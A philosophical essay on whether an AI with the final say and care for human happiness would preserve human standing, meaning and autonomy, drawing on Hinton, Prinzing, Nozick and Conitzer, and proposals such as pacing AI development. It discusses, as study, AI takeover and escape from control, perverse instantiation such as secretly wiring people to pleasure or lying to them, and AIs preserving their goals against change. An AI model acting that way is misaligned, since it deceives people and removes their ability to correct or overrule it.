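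Such examples are only partly reassuring about AI. Haydn's prince could not write the symphonies himself, whereas the AI could. A Haydn in the example future would therefore have much less effect on music, but this would result from the AI's ability and would also be true if the AI were only an adviser. The AI's power matters more in Douglass's case. He was born into slavery, escaped, and had his greatest influence by fighting it. Someone who resented the AI's rule would have nowhere to escape to and no prospect of defeating it.

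Krook's comparison with conservatorship explains lost standing better than lost meaning. A court appoints a guardian for a man because he falls below the ordinary standard of competence, not merely because his sister would manage his money better. People in the example future would be as competent as people are now, but the AI could treat them as though they fell below that standard.

### How the example future does

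The AI's power meets all three parts of Pettit's definition and has none of the features that Kolodny thinks make inequality harmless. Therefore, even if the AI never refused them anything, people in the example future would have lower social standing than if the same AI only advised them.

It is harder to say how much the loss would matter, because many people already have masters. Sparrow remarks that many women and many employees will recognise the habit of anticipating a powerful person's wishes. In the example future, nobody would need to please a boss to pay the rent, and the AI would presumably stop a violent husband. His wife would exchange a master she feared for one she had no reason to fear, and she would be closer to an equal among other people. She would have good reason to welcome that change, and even better reason to welcome an AI that protected her from her husband but otherwise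 let her run her own life.

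## What changes if the AI values human happiness for its own sake?

A woman who leaves a violent husband for a kind machine is safe only while the machine stays kind, so she has good reason to ask why it is kind. Butler expected machines to treat people as people treated their horses, which in 1863 mostly meant feeding and stabling animals that did useful work. The number of horses in the United States peaked at about 26 million around 1920. Tractors and cars then did the work better, and a century later only about a quarter as many were left. People keep most of those because they enjoy riding or like horses.

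### Being kept after one stops being useful

The plough horse had instrumental value, which lasted as long as the farmer needed a plough pulled. An old horse that a retired couple keeps in a paddock has terminal value for its owners, so a new tractor can't threaten its place. In the example future, an AI that valued people only for their work would have no more reason to feed them than a farmer with a tractor has to feed a plough team. But the AI in that future values human happiness for its own sake, so its reason to look after people doesn't depend on what they can do and doesn't weaken as machines become more capable.

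Care is less secure when it depends on someone else's wishes. A father who feeds his daughter's hamster only because she loves it may stop if she loses interest. An AI that looked after people only because its owners told it to might likewise stop if their instructions changed. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to today's AI, thinks current systems are like this. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that their main concern is not human well-being but "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

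The AI's terminal goal in the example future is happiness, though, and valuing happiness is not quite the same as valuing the people who have it. A wine lover may care about wine for its own sake and feel no loyalty to any particular bottle. If the AI wants as much human happiness as possible, it has a reason to prefer cheerful people to gloomy ones, and it might gently encourage the cheerful to have more children. If it wants each existing person to be happy, it has no reason to replace a gloomy man, because that wouldn't make him any happier. "Values human happiness" can mean either goal, so anyone judging such a future needs to know which one its builders meant.

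### Is happiness the right thing to value?

Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines scientists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She can choose her experiences in advance, and once inside she won't know she is there. If nothing mattered to people except how their lives feel from the inside, it would be hard to see why anyone should refuse to enter.

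Nozick thought most people would refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just feel as though they had done them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. They also want contact with a reality that other people did not make up.

Nozick then imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the real world any result that its user would have produced. This avoids some of the complaints about illusion, since the novel or the bridge would exist, but he still thought something was missing. He suggested that people want to live their own lives, and that no machine can do this for them. The AI in the example future is much like a result machine, because it supplies the cure without the years of research a human would have put into finding it.

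People may be reluctant to plug into the experience machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that their whole lives had been a simulation. Nearly half of those who were told nothing about their real lives said they would stay in it. This finding weakens the experience machine as evidence that people insist on reality. But it doesn't show that people care only about pleasure, since some may stay for the friends and work they know.

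Today, someone who dislikes the idea of the experience machine can stay out of it. If an AI had the final say and cared only about happy feelings, it would treat her refusal as just another fact about her moods. It could connect her while she slept, and she would wake up believing that it had respected her refusal.

Bostrom calls this kind of result a perverse instantiation, meaning one that achieves a goal by following the wording of the instruction but not its intent. In the standard example, which Prinzing gives in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, a machine told to maximise human happiness puts electrodes in everyone's brain and leaves them in a drooling, empty euphoria.

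The people in the example future travel, study and see their friends, so their AI evidently hasn't done this. Either it takes happiness to mean something broader than pleasant feeling, or something else restrains it. If it takes happiness to mean satisfaction with life as a whole, it could still increase that satisfaction by telling a novelist whom nobody reads that she has admirers on every continent. A better definition might rule out this trick too, but the builders would need to anticipate every trick, and the AI would be much better than they are at finding new ones.

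### An AI that loves people

Prinzing proposes giving the AI the final goal of loving humanity instead. This would combine companionate love, which close friends and relatives feel, with compassionate love, which is a response to someone in distress or need. It would exclude romantic love and attachment to one particular person. Psychologists who ask people what love involves repeatedly find the same five central features: trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect. Being invested in the other person's well-being for that person's own sake also seems essential. When researchers described a relationship in which one person lacked this investment, people found it contradictory to call it love.

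Love has two advantages over happiness as a goal. First, the AI would care about particular people, so it could not satisfy its goal by replacing them with happier ones. Second, as Prinzing points out, love has limits and does not try to maximise anything. A surgeon who killed a healthy man to save five others with his organs could not plausibly say he had loved the man he killed. Honesty would also rule out the novelist's imaginary admirers, and respect would rule out connecting a sleeping woman to a machine she had refused.

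A loving AI might also be better for human achievement. Prinzing observes that a father who wants his daughter to flourish sometimes has to step back and let her struggle. An AI that only wanted Scott to be happy would have followed him to the South Pole with a rescue craft. If it loved him, it might have stayed away because he asked it to.

An AI that loves people might still deny them what they want. In Prinzing's example, Bea wants a house by the sea, but Abe, who loves her, doesn't give her one because he thinks it would be bad for her. This is reasonable between two people, because Bea can buy the house herself. If Abe controlled every house on the coast, he would decide whether she could live there. In reply to a similar worry, Prinzing argues that autonomy is an important part of well-being, so a loving AI would be strongly averse to imposing its own idea of a good life on anyone.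 That aversion would protect people a great deal in practice, but the decision still wouldn't be Bea's, and Sparrow's complaint about kindness applies to love as well.

Human love may be harder to use as a model for AI than Prinzing hopes. The AI is supposed to learn what love requires by studying human relationships, but friends and spouses can usually refuse each other's help, argue back and leave. Their respect for each other has developed partly because they can do these things. The closest human example of love combined with nearly complete power is a parent's love for a small child, and an AI that studied it might learn to treat everyone like a small child.

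### Does being valued make a life significant?

A person's worth does not depend on whether others love them or hold them in contempt. People in the example future would matter just as much if the AI lost interest in them, though they would be in much more danger.

Meaning is a harder case, because many people have thought that their lives have meaning through their relation to a higher being. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz calls one version of this view "purpose theory", on which a life has meaning if it fulfils God's purpose. He finds the theory attractive at first sight because it explains what it could mean to exist for a reason and fits the widespread belief that a meaningful life takes more than satisfying whatever desires one happens to have. Other believers care less about fulfilling a purpose and more about being close to God. The encyclopedia article *Life, Meaning and Value of*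 quotes a Jewish essay in which moments of nearness to God give meaning to the whole of life, including the parts that feel far from him.

The philosopher Kurt Baier attacked the appeal to purpose in a 1957 lecture, *The Meaning of Life*. He distinguished the purposes people have when they act from the purpose for which somebody makes a thing. A man can have the first kind whether or not anyone made him for anything, but Baier argued that attributing the second kind to him is an insult. Asking a man in livery at a garden party what his purpose is would be like asking what he is for, and would reduce him to the level of a gadget, a domestic animal or a slave.

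A believer can answer that serving a perfectly good being is no disgrace, and that a loving God might want people to exist for their own sake. The insult does seem worst when the maker wants only the service. Parents who had a child to get a farmhand have wronged her in a way that parents who wanted a child to love have not. It also helps to distinguish, as Richard Swinburne does, the purpose anyone had in making human beings from what would give their lives meaning. Someone could be created for a trivial purpose and still have an excellent source of meaning, such as a man whose parents had him to save their marriage and who became a devoted nurse.

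Baier's complaint hardly applies to people in the example future, because the AI did not make them for a purpose. People did make the AI for a purpose, so if it turned out to be a person, it would have more reason to feel insulted than they do. The complaint would apply, however, to children whom the AI arranged to have born because they would add to the world's happiness, since they would exist to serve its goal.

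Even if this AI's care spares people an insult, there is reason to doubt that it could give their lives meaning, because the AI's makers could have given it almost any final goal. If they had told it to count the grains of sand on Boracay, it would have been just as devoted to the sand, and the sand would have been no more significant as a result. God's love is supposed to be different because God knows what deserves love, whereas the AI cares about people because engineers decided that it should.

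Human love has causes of this sort too. A mother loves her baby partly because evolution shaped her to, and nobody thinks that makes her love worthless to the child. Her love matters because she and the child share a life in which they come to know each other. If people could have that kind of relationship with the AI, it might add meaning to their lives as other good relationships do. This depends on whether the AI feels anything. Prinzing sees no reason for scepticism about artificial emotions, but the description of the example future leaves open whether this AI has them. If it feels nothing, it would still look after people very well, but only other people would be fond of them.

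### Mothers, pets and colleagues

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, Hinton made the best-known proposal for an AI that cares about people. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. He thought companies were wrong to plan on keeping AI submissive to humans, because machines much smarter than people would find ways round any control. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton wanted researchers to build in "maternal instincts" so that AI would still care about people after it became more powerful than them. He admitted he did not know how to do this.

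Hinton argues that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. "Control" is too strong a word, because a baby influences its mother's decisions without making them. Hinton's proposal would make people safe but leave them without the final say, as he seems to recognise. TechCentral.ie (2026), which calls the idea sexist, quotes him explaining that you can fire an assistant but "you can’t fire your mother".

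The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, answered the next day that this was "the wrong way to frame it". She told Egan that she wanted AI to preserve human dignity and agency, and that nobody should be asked, or should choose, to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred collaborative relationships between humans and AI.

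Hinton and Li are mostly answering different questions. He wants to know how people could survive beside machines they cannot control, and she objects to the position his answer would put people in. Her objection is good, but she avoids his problem by expecting AI to remain something people use. When the two shared a stage at the same conference in August 2026, she again called AI "a tool" and asked for "science, not science fiction", according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs*. Hinton expected AI to be smarter than people at everything in less than twenty years. If he is right, someone who shares Li's values will need to explain how people could keep their agency beside a machine that is no longer a tool.

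The word "mother" also blurs an important difference between love for a child and love for a pet. People want different things for each. The table compares children and pets with colleagues.

| | Looked after when of no use | Helped to make their own decisions | Able to refuse the other's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loved pet | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Loved child | Yes | Yes | More each year |
| Respected colleague | Not necessarily | Expected to manage already | Yes |
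| Person in the example future | Yes | If it makes them happier | No |

A family may keep a dog that has grown old and blind, while a company would dismiss an accountant who could no longer do the work. The dog has more security than the accountant but less say. An AI that values human happiness for its own sake would give people the dog's kind of security, but they would need some other source for the kind of say the accountant has.

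Rousse (2026) argues in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that a good caregiver tries to develop the other person's ability to act, and above all their ability to care about things. Most parents want this for a child in a way that hardly any owner wants it for a dog. Rousse contrasts this kind of care with "catering", which means supplying whatever people want at the moment. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned that people might become like passengers on a cruise ship run by machines and forget how to maintain their own civilisation. Rousse thinks the greater danger is that people would stop caring much about anything.

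On this view, caring is a set of skills that people lose without practice. These skills include letting something unexpected matter to you, putting a vague concern into words, committing yourself without a guarantee, and making and keeping promises with others. A couple might ask an AI to settle every disagreement with a fair and tactful message. Each message might be better than either partner could have written, but after ten years neither would know how to apologise.

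An AI whose goal was happiness would have reason to give people what they want, since they enjoy getting it. If Rousse is right, an AI that cared about people's whole lives would leave them some difficulties. This would not make people the AI's equals, and Rousse does not claim that it would. Rousse agrees that carers should sometimes go against what someone wants now for her own good. Parents do this too, but they lose the right to as the child grows up. A father who still chose his daughter's friends when she was forty would have failed at raising her, even if he chose well.

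### Serving creatures who don't understand

An AI that wanted to do exactly what people would choose might still find that people had no view about most of its options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this problem through seven short imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants and sincerely try to do what the ants would want, as the ants themselves understand it.

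In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colonies and kill anteaters with spears. They never develop medicine, because ants have no idea of it, and when a disease kills many ants, the humans don't know what to do. In the second, the humans have more freedom and enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have predicted this or understood an explanation of it.

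In the next three memoirs, the humans work under limits meant to prevent such disasters. In one, they study the fungus that is killing the ants but carry on with their usual tasks. In another, they may only give the ants information, but nobody can explain infectious disease to an ant. In the third, they may act on their knowledge, but only in ways an ant would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony but cannot make an antifungal drug, so many colonies die anyway.

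In the sixth memoir, human scientists fill laboratories on Mars and are spreading through the galaxy to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing of the sun. The anthill is sacred, so the ants stay on Earth, unchanged. They don't know that other planets exist, or even what a planet is.

In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. It has decided, though not all members agreed, that some ants would like to travel close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is a right answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant.

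The humans can help the ants more if they go beyond what ants can understand, but the ants then have less influence over what happens. Conitzer notes that the Council might give up and simply maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. It would then be following its own opinion of what is good for ants. The AI in the example future starts from that position, because its makers chose happiness as the goal before anyone knew what options it would have.

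Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" resembles the Council's method. As Prinzing explains, the AI would do what people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Prinzing objects that nobody has seen an extrapolated volition, so the AI would have no examples to learn from, whereas the world is full of loving relationships. Prinzing also expects hermits and hedge-fund managers to agree on little beyond food and shelter, however wise they became. Conitzer's objection is deeper than this one about disagreement among people, because it would apply even if there were only one ant.

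Unlike ants, people can think about what they don't understand. They could tell an AI to do nothing irreversible without asking them, or to avoid plans it cannot explain, though both rules would have a drawback like that of the missing antifungal drug. Conitzer doubts that a superintelligence would go only a little beyond what people could learn with time and help. Quantum physics is a century old and still has no good intuitive explanation. Hinton is more pessimistic. According to ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026), he expects that AI will one day tell people things they can no more understand than rats can understand prime numbers.

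The quantum example can also support a more hopeful conclusion. Most voters don't intuitively understand nuclear physics, yet they can decide sensibly whether they want a reactor near their town if they know what it would do for them and what could go wrong. That kind of knowledge may be enough for judging many of an AI's plans. It would not be enough for plans whose benefits and dangers humans lacked the concepts to understand, and nobody can say how many of those there would be.

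The sixth memoir is also a useful test of what it means to be significant. In a sense, the ants have an enormous effect, because an entire galaxy is organised around them and would look completely different if they had never existed. But hardly anyone would conclude that an ant's life had become more meaningful than it was when humans ignored it. The ants haven't done any of this, asked for it or noticed it. A being can be the reason for everything that happens and still have no part in it, like an heiress who has been in a coma since birth while her trustees build a business empire in her name.

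People in the example future would be better placed than these ants, because they would know that the AI existed and could understand and enjoy much of what it did. But if it spent most of the galaxy's resources on their behalf in ways they could never follow, this work would make them safer but add very little to their significance.

### Would the care last?

Bostrom and others argue that an intelligent agent will normally protect its final goals, because if they changed, it would stop pursuing the ones it has now. Hinton applies this to his AI mothers. He told the 2025 conference that most of them would not want to lose their maternal instinct "because they don’t want us to die". An ordinary mother would probably refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her children, even if it would make her life much easier.

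Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* gives a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would keep caring about people. The argument that it would protect its goals follows Hume, who held that reason serves desires and cannot by itself tell anyone what to want. Followers of Kant believe that some things are worth wanting and that fully rational beings would come to agree on them. If they are right, a superintelligence trying to understand the universe might discover some higher purpose in which people played no part, and then set them aside, perhaps with regret. The essay adds that a machine can look after people reliably only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals and relationships, so the machines we could best trust to care might also be the ones most open to being argued out of it.

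This is possible, but only if moral facts exist, they would motivate any mind that discovered them, and they imply that people don't matter. The third condition is the hardest to believe. If a toothache is bad, it is hard to see how a discovery about the cosmos could change that. Conitzer notes that the same belief in moral facts makes some people more willing to leave things to a superintelligence, since it would be more likely than they are to find out what is right.

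The goal could also stay the same while its effects changed. In a comment on the essay, a reader named Joe objects that Hume never said facts make no difference to what people want. Someone who wants to drink what she thinks is gin will stop wanting it when she learns that it is petrol. An AI that valued happiness for a thousand years might similarly revise its view of what happiness is, and people might not recognise the new version as happiness.

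At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton himself questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would survive if the AI could rewrite its own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, 2026).

In early work on this question, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) trained small neural networks in a simple simulated world where people get thirsty and ask for water. Each network earns a reward for its own separate task but can also bring the water, which is sometimes poisoned and must be replaced first. During training, a "mother" network corrects harmful choices and is then removed.

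The trained network combines a fixed list of harms, a learned score between 0 and 1 for how acceptable each action is to the person affected, and a veto. If any available action scores at least one half, the veto blocks every action that scores below one half. The network then picks the remaining action that brings it the most reward. With these protections, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, even after further learning. Balogh also analysed a softer rule that multiplied the network's reward by the acceptability score and blocked nothing. Under that rule, a large enough reward for ignoring the thirsty person could outweigh the harm.

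The result is encouraging as engineering, though the network's world has only 27 kinds of situation. Much of the result comes from the veto, which the network has no power to remove. Balogh says there is no general result about whether the network would keep the mechanism if it had the choice. Hinton's argument about mothers depends on that choice, and a superintelligence with the final say would face it.

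### Would care hide the gap?

An AI that wanted people to be happy would notice that comparing themselves with it made some of them miserable. *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, describes how such an AI might respond. A superintelligence called CelestAI has instructions to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". People upload their minds into its virtual world and become cartoon ponies, and CelestAI creates a circle of friends to suit each one.

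CelestAI could presumably be everybody's friend itself, but few people would enjoy spending every day with a companion who was better than they were at everything. Most people are more comfortable at some distance from geniuses, and with friends of about their own ability they can forget that CelestAI is running the world.

This differs from the experience machine because the friends are real people, with feelings and lives as valuable as anyone's. When a newcomer tells a joke, somebody real laughs. Care of this kind could repair quite a lot, since the newcomer may have peers again and standing in a community, and could perhaps be needed by someone who would miss them.

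The arrangement is much worse from the friends' side. CelestAI made them to play a part in somebody else's life, which is what Baier found degrading. The arrangement also weakens what the newcomer gains. Admiration means something partly because the people who give it might have admired someone else, but CelestAI chose these friends because they would get on with the newcomer. If parents paid classmates to come to a lonely boy's birthday party, he might have a lovely afternoon, but most boys would be crushed to find out.

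An AI could keep the gap out of sight more gently, through tact. A concert pianist at a family party can leave the piano to her nephew without pretending that she cannot play. In the same way, an AI could stay away from amateur chess clubs, keep its proofs to itself until someone asked for them, and let people organise their own festivals. This would not be deception, because the AI would tell the truth to anyone who wanted it. A loving AI in Prinzing's sense would have to, since honesty is part of love. An AI that valued only happiness would not have that reason to be honest, and might decide that people were better off not knowing how little depended on them.

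### What care repairs and what it leaves

An AI that values human happiness for its own sake makes up for what people would lose by being useless in a world run by others. In the example future, people keep their food and homes after their labour has lost its market value, and machines that are more productive don't outbid them for land. The AI gives weight to their interests no matter how many greater minds exist. It can also find them teachers and time for difficult projects, and if its care is more like love than a wish to keep them content, it will sometimes let them fail. These are very large benefits, since most people in history have had far less security and have often had masters as well.

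An AI's care for human happiness would not reduce the losses that come from its ability. It could tactfully hold back in some fields, but it could not decently let patients die so that a human researcher could have the satisfaction of saving them. People who believe that a good life includes meeting strangers' serious needs would still miss out on that, and the better the AI cared for people, the fewer such needs there would be.

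The loss of the final say is different, because a caring AI could do something about it. An AI whose goal is happiness has little reason to give people the final say unless they are unhappy without it. An AI that respected people might hand most decisions back to them and intervene only to stop serious harm to others. They would then live much as free people do, and many might never notice a difference. But if the AI could take the decisions back whenever it changed its mind, their freedom would still depend on its permission. To end that dependence, the AI would have to make itself unable to overrule them, knowing that they would sometimes choose badly and be less happy as a result.

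## Comparing arrangements that might protect human standing

An AI that made itself unable to overrule people would be giving up power it already had. Most proposals that could protect human standing would start earlier, by changing what kind of AI people build, where it operates, how soon it arrives or what people are like. These proposals were often designed for other purposes, such as preventing a catastrophe, so one can serve its purpose very well and still do little for human standing.

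### AI that is not a person

In *Nonsentient Optimizers* (2008), Yudkowsky considered building a very powerful AI that its makers would know was not sentient, meaning it had no experiences. Part of the worry was that an AI that predicted people by modelling them in enough detail might create conscious minds and leave them trapped inside it. If the AI itself was not a person either, many other ethical problems would become simpler. *Amputation of Destiny* adds that creating a new kind of sentient mind is "a huge and non-undoable act". Engineers who built an AI without feelings could perhaps add them later, but if they regretted doing so, they could not just delete the person they had created.

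This arrangement mainly protects worth. An AI with no experiences and no personhood would not be a super-beneficiary whose pleasures might outweigh human needs, and it would not reduce humanity's share of the value in the universe. The arrangement would also remove one objection to taking power back. People who switched off the AI in the example future would wrong nobody, because it would not have a person's claim to go on living, though they would still need the ability to switch it off. In other respects their position would be the same, because an AI surgeon that feels nothing can still outperform every human surgeon and refuse to be overruled.

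The difficulty is knowing that a machine is not a person. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* describes a test that must return 1 for anything that is a person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that the machine is not a person. A test that always returned 1 would meet this requirement, so the test is useful only if it returns 0 for some machines worth building. In theory, such a test requires solving only half the puzzle of consciousness, since it never has to establish that something is conscious. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can, in practice, resolve only half of their confusion about consciousness.

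People would give up the chance to have an AI that was fond of them. Meeting the extra requirement might also take years, and a commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* warns that builders with lower standards could finish first.

Failure would be hard to detect. A conscious machine might deny having feelings because its makers had trained it to, and an unconscious one might describe its feelings movingly because it had learned from human writing. People might also make the opposite mistake and treat a mere program as a person. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a robot Chesterman describes as a chatbot with a silicone face. That was a publicity stunt, but a superintelligence that wanted legal rights would presumably make a more persuasive case for them.

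### Places where superior minds stay out

One remedy in *Amputation of Destiny* is to keep superintelligences off the "local playing field". Chess tournaments already do a modest version of this by banning players from consulting a program. A more ambitious version would set aside whole towns or professions, or perhaps a national government, for people to run without AI help.

Such areas would restore much of what human effort loses in the example future. In a town with no AI doctors, patients would need human ones, and those doctors would work with colleagues they could understand and correct. If the town's politics were also free of AI, its people would decide their own future, at least within the town.

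Patients would suffer most of the harm. Suppose a child in the town had a cancer that human doctors cured half the time and the AI always cured. Her parents might have chosen to live there, but she did not, and it would be monstrous to let her die to keep the oncologists useful. A decent version would therefore let anyone leave for treatment, and then the oncologists would see only the patients who preferred them. The idea works far better for activities where failure mainly hurts the person who fails, such as mountaineering or composing.

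Those activities may not need a fence. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay recalls a scene in *Look to Windward* in which a famous composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind says it could, and that this takes nothing away from what he has done. Some composers would find that comforting and others would stop composing, so it seems sensible to have the fence for those who want it.

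North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is a real example of a protected area. Indian law forbids outsiders to approach, and the islanders hunt, fish and settle their own affairs largely as they choose. Their skills matter because they have no one else's to rely on. But they live this way because a far stronger state allows it, and they could not stop that state from withdrawing its protection. People would be in the same position if an AI stayed out of human areas only as a courtesy.

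An area of this kind would probably fail gradually. People would ask for an exception for emergencies, then for difficult diagnoses, then for anything a tired doctor might get wrong. Another sign of failure would be cheating, such as students handing in AI-written homework. If young people kept leaving and nobody moved in, that would suggest the residents had valued the arrangement more in theory than in practice.

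### Growing along with the machines

People could try to become greater minds themselves instead of keeping such minds away. They would aim to do this at a rate that is good for their lives, which *Amputation of Destiny* calls "eudaimonic." They might use drugs, genetic changes, or devices that connect the brain to a computer. The most drastic method is brain emulation, since an emulated person, like one of Hanson's ems, could run faster on more hardware.

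Enhancing people is the only one of the six arrangements that could narrow the gap in ability. An enhanced person might follow the AI's reasoning, find mistakes in it and contribute something the AI needed. Whether she caught up would also depend on how fast the AI improved. If its abilities doubled every year and hers doubled every ten, she would understand more each year but still fall further behind.

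The same arithmetic applies between people. A commenter called Zubon points out that among billions of people, somebody is bound to want to grow as fast as possible. Suppose everyone starts with an ability of 1, and some people double their abilities every year while others take ten years.

| Years | Fast growers | Slow growers | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 5 | 32 | 1.4 | 23 times |
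| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 512 times |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4 | 262,144 times |

Ability has no natural unit, so the exact figures mean little, but any steady difference in growth rates produces a widening gap. Here, the fast growers become more than 100 times as able as the slow growers in less than seven and a half years. After twenty years, the slow growers are four times as able as anyone is today, which is a great improvement, but they share a planet with people whose ability has grown a million-fold. The superior minds would now be human, and some might be the slow growers' siblings, but that probably wouldn't make them easier to argue with.

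In his reply to Zubon, Yudkowsky offers two ways to prevent this. One is to separate people who grow too fast from the rest. The other, stranger one is to slow their experience of time so that everyone's abilities grow at the same rate by the clock. In the example above, fast growers would run at a tenth of normal speed. Over twenty calendar years they would experience only two, double their abilities twice and end up at 4, like everyone else.

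This could work only for emulated people, since nobody can slow a living brain like this. It would also make ordinary life difficult. A woman slowed tenfold would hear her friends speak at 1,500 words a minute. If they invited her to dinner a week ahead, the wait would feel to her like about 17 hours. She would also be less able than they were in one respect, because she would take ten times as long to answer them. Another commenter worries that people would care a great deal about how fast they were running, and that society would split into groups who could no longer talk to each other.

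A simpler rule would be a common speed limit, under which nobody could double their abilities more than once every ten years. Zubon objects that it is "an odd moral stance" to restrict one person's intelligence because another isn't ready for it. We don't stop a gifted child from reading ahead so that her classmates can keep up. Yudkowsky answers that unlimited growth isn't a private matter if everyone has to compete together, because people who would prefer to grow slowly would have to speed up to avoid falling behind. Sports ban dangerous drugs for a similar reason, to protect athletes who would rather not take them from having to compete against those who do.

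The answer is good when growth brings power over others, but much weaker when it doesn't. A woman who wants to understand quantum gravity and live alone on an asteroid threatens nobody's standing. It would be fairer to limit what fast growers could do to other people than to limit their growth, just as we give each person one vote but let them grow as clever as they like. But someone 262,144 times as able as the electorate might be able to get her way with only one vote.

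A common limit would also favour some people over others. If everyone grows at the same rate, someone who starts out twice as able as his neighbour will stay twice as able. People with an early lead would therefore have a reason to support the limit. A fairer version would let people who are behind grow faster until they caught up, and exempt treatment for conditions such as dementia.

A commenter objects that if everyone rose to the same standard, nobody could stand out except by luck. That is true, but it concerns rank. People must be roughly equal to be peers but unequal for some to stand out, so no arrangement could give everyone as much of both as they wanted.

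Another commenter thinks Yudkowsky's argument supports improving human beings before building any superintelligence. Wiser people might make better decisions about AI, but as someone else replies, people have been trying to make human beings reliably good for at least 4,000 years, without much success. Engineers might in principle prove an AI's software correct and then copy it.

If enhancement began to fail, the first signs would probably be social. Fast and slow growers would stop marrying each other, and the fast would hold most of the important offices. The fast would give shorter and shorter explanations of what they were doing, and eventually the slow would stop asking for them.

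### Slower development

A limit on AI development restricts how quickly new systems improve, not how quickly any one of them thinks. The example future starts after AI has gained the final say, so such a limit would have to come earlier. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for such a limit. They believed that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

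The most detailed proposal from a company comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law that would make each company assess risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer (Amodei, quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

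Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which suggests that even a few weeks can help people who know how to use the time.

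Häggström assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, so 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, even if nobody made any progress during them. He says the inadequacy of this nearly left him speechless. By the same method, 60-day waits would add 360 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and reaches much lower figures. It estimates that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by 126 days and 14-day waits by 37. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

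These estimates depend on uncertain forecasts, but the reasoning behind the lower ones is persuasive. A rule that takes away a researcher's newest AI assistant but leaves last month's would not delay the work for long. Amodei's earlier essay suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time.

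There may also be little time to start. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that, unless someone deliberately slows progress, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years and, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, an international agreement. The AI Futures Project therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would miss out on its benefits.

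This argument is almost entirely about safety. Delay would do less for standing, because people would be no better able to correct a superintelligence's reasoning in 2031 than in 2030. It could, however, give them time to set up the other arrangements and to decide together whether they wanted this kind of future. For that, 126 days is very short. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force, about ten times as long.

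For human control of the future, who sets the pace matters at least as much as the number of days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. If a few executives chose when superintelligence should arrive, everyone else would have as little say as before, even if the executives chose well.

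The main drawback of slowing down is that people would die of diseases a faster AI could have cured. Failure should be easier to detect than with most of the other arrangements, because outsiders can measure the pace of progress. If models kept improving faster despite the waits, the limit would not be working. The limit could also slow progress but be wasted if nobody used the extra months.

### Decisions that people can reverse

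The arrangement that most directly addresses the loss of the final say would let people challenge and reverse the AI's decisions. The woman whom the AI would not allow to learn to fly could ask for its reasons and appeal to a human panel, and if the panel agreed with her, she could learn. The AI could still run almost everything, but each of its decisions would stand only because people had not reversed it.

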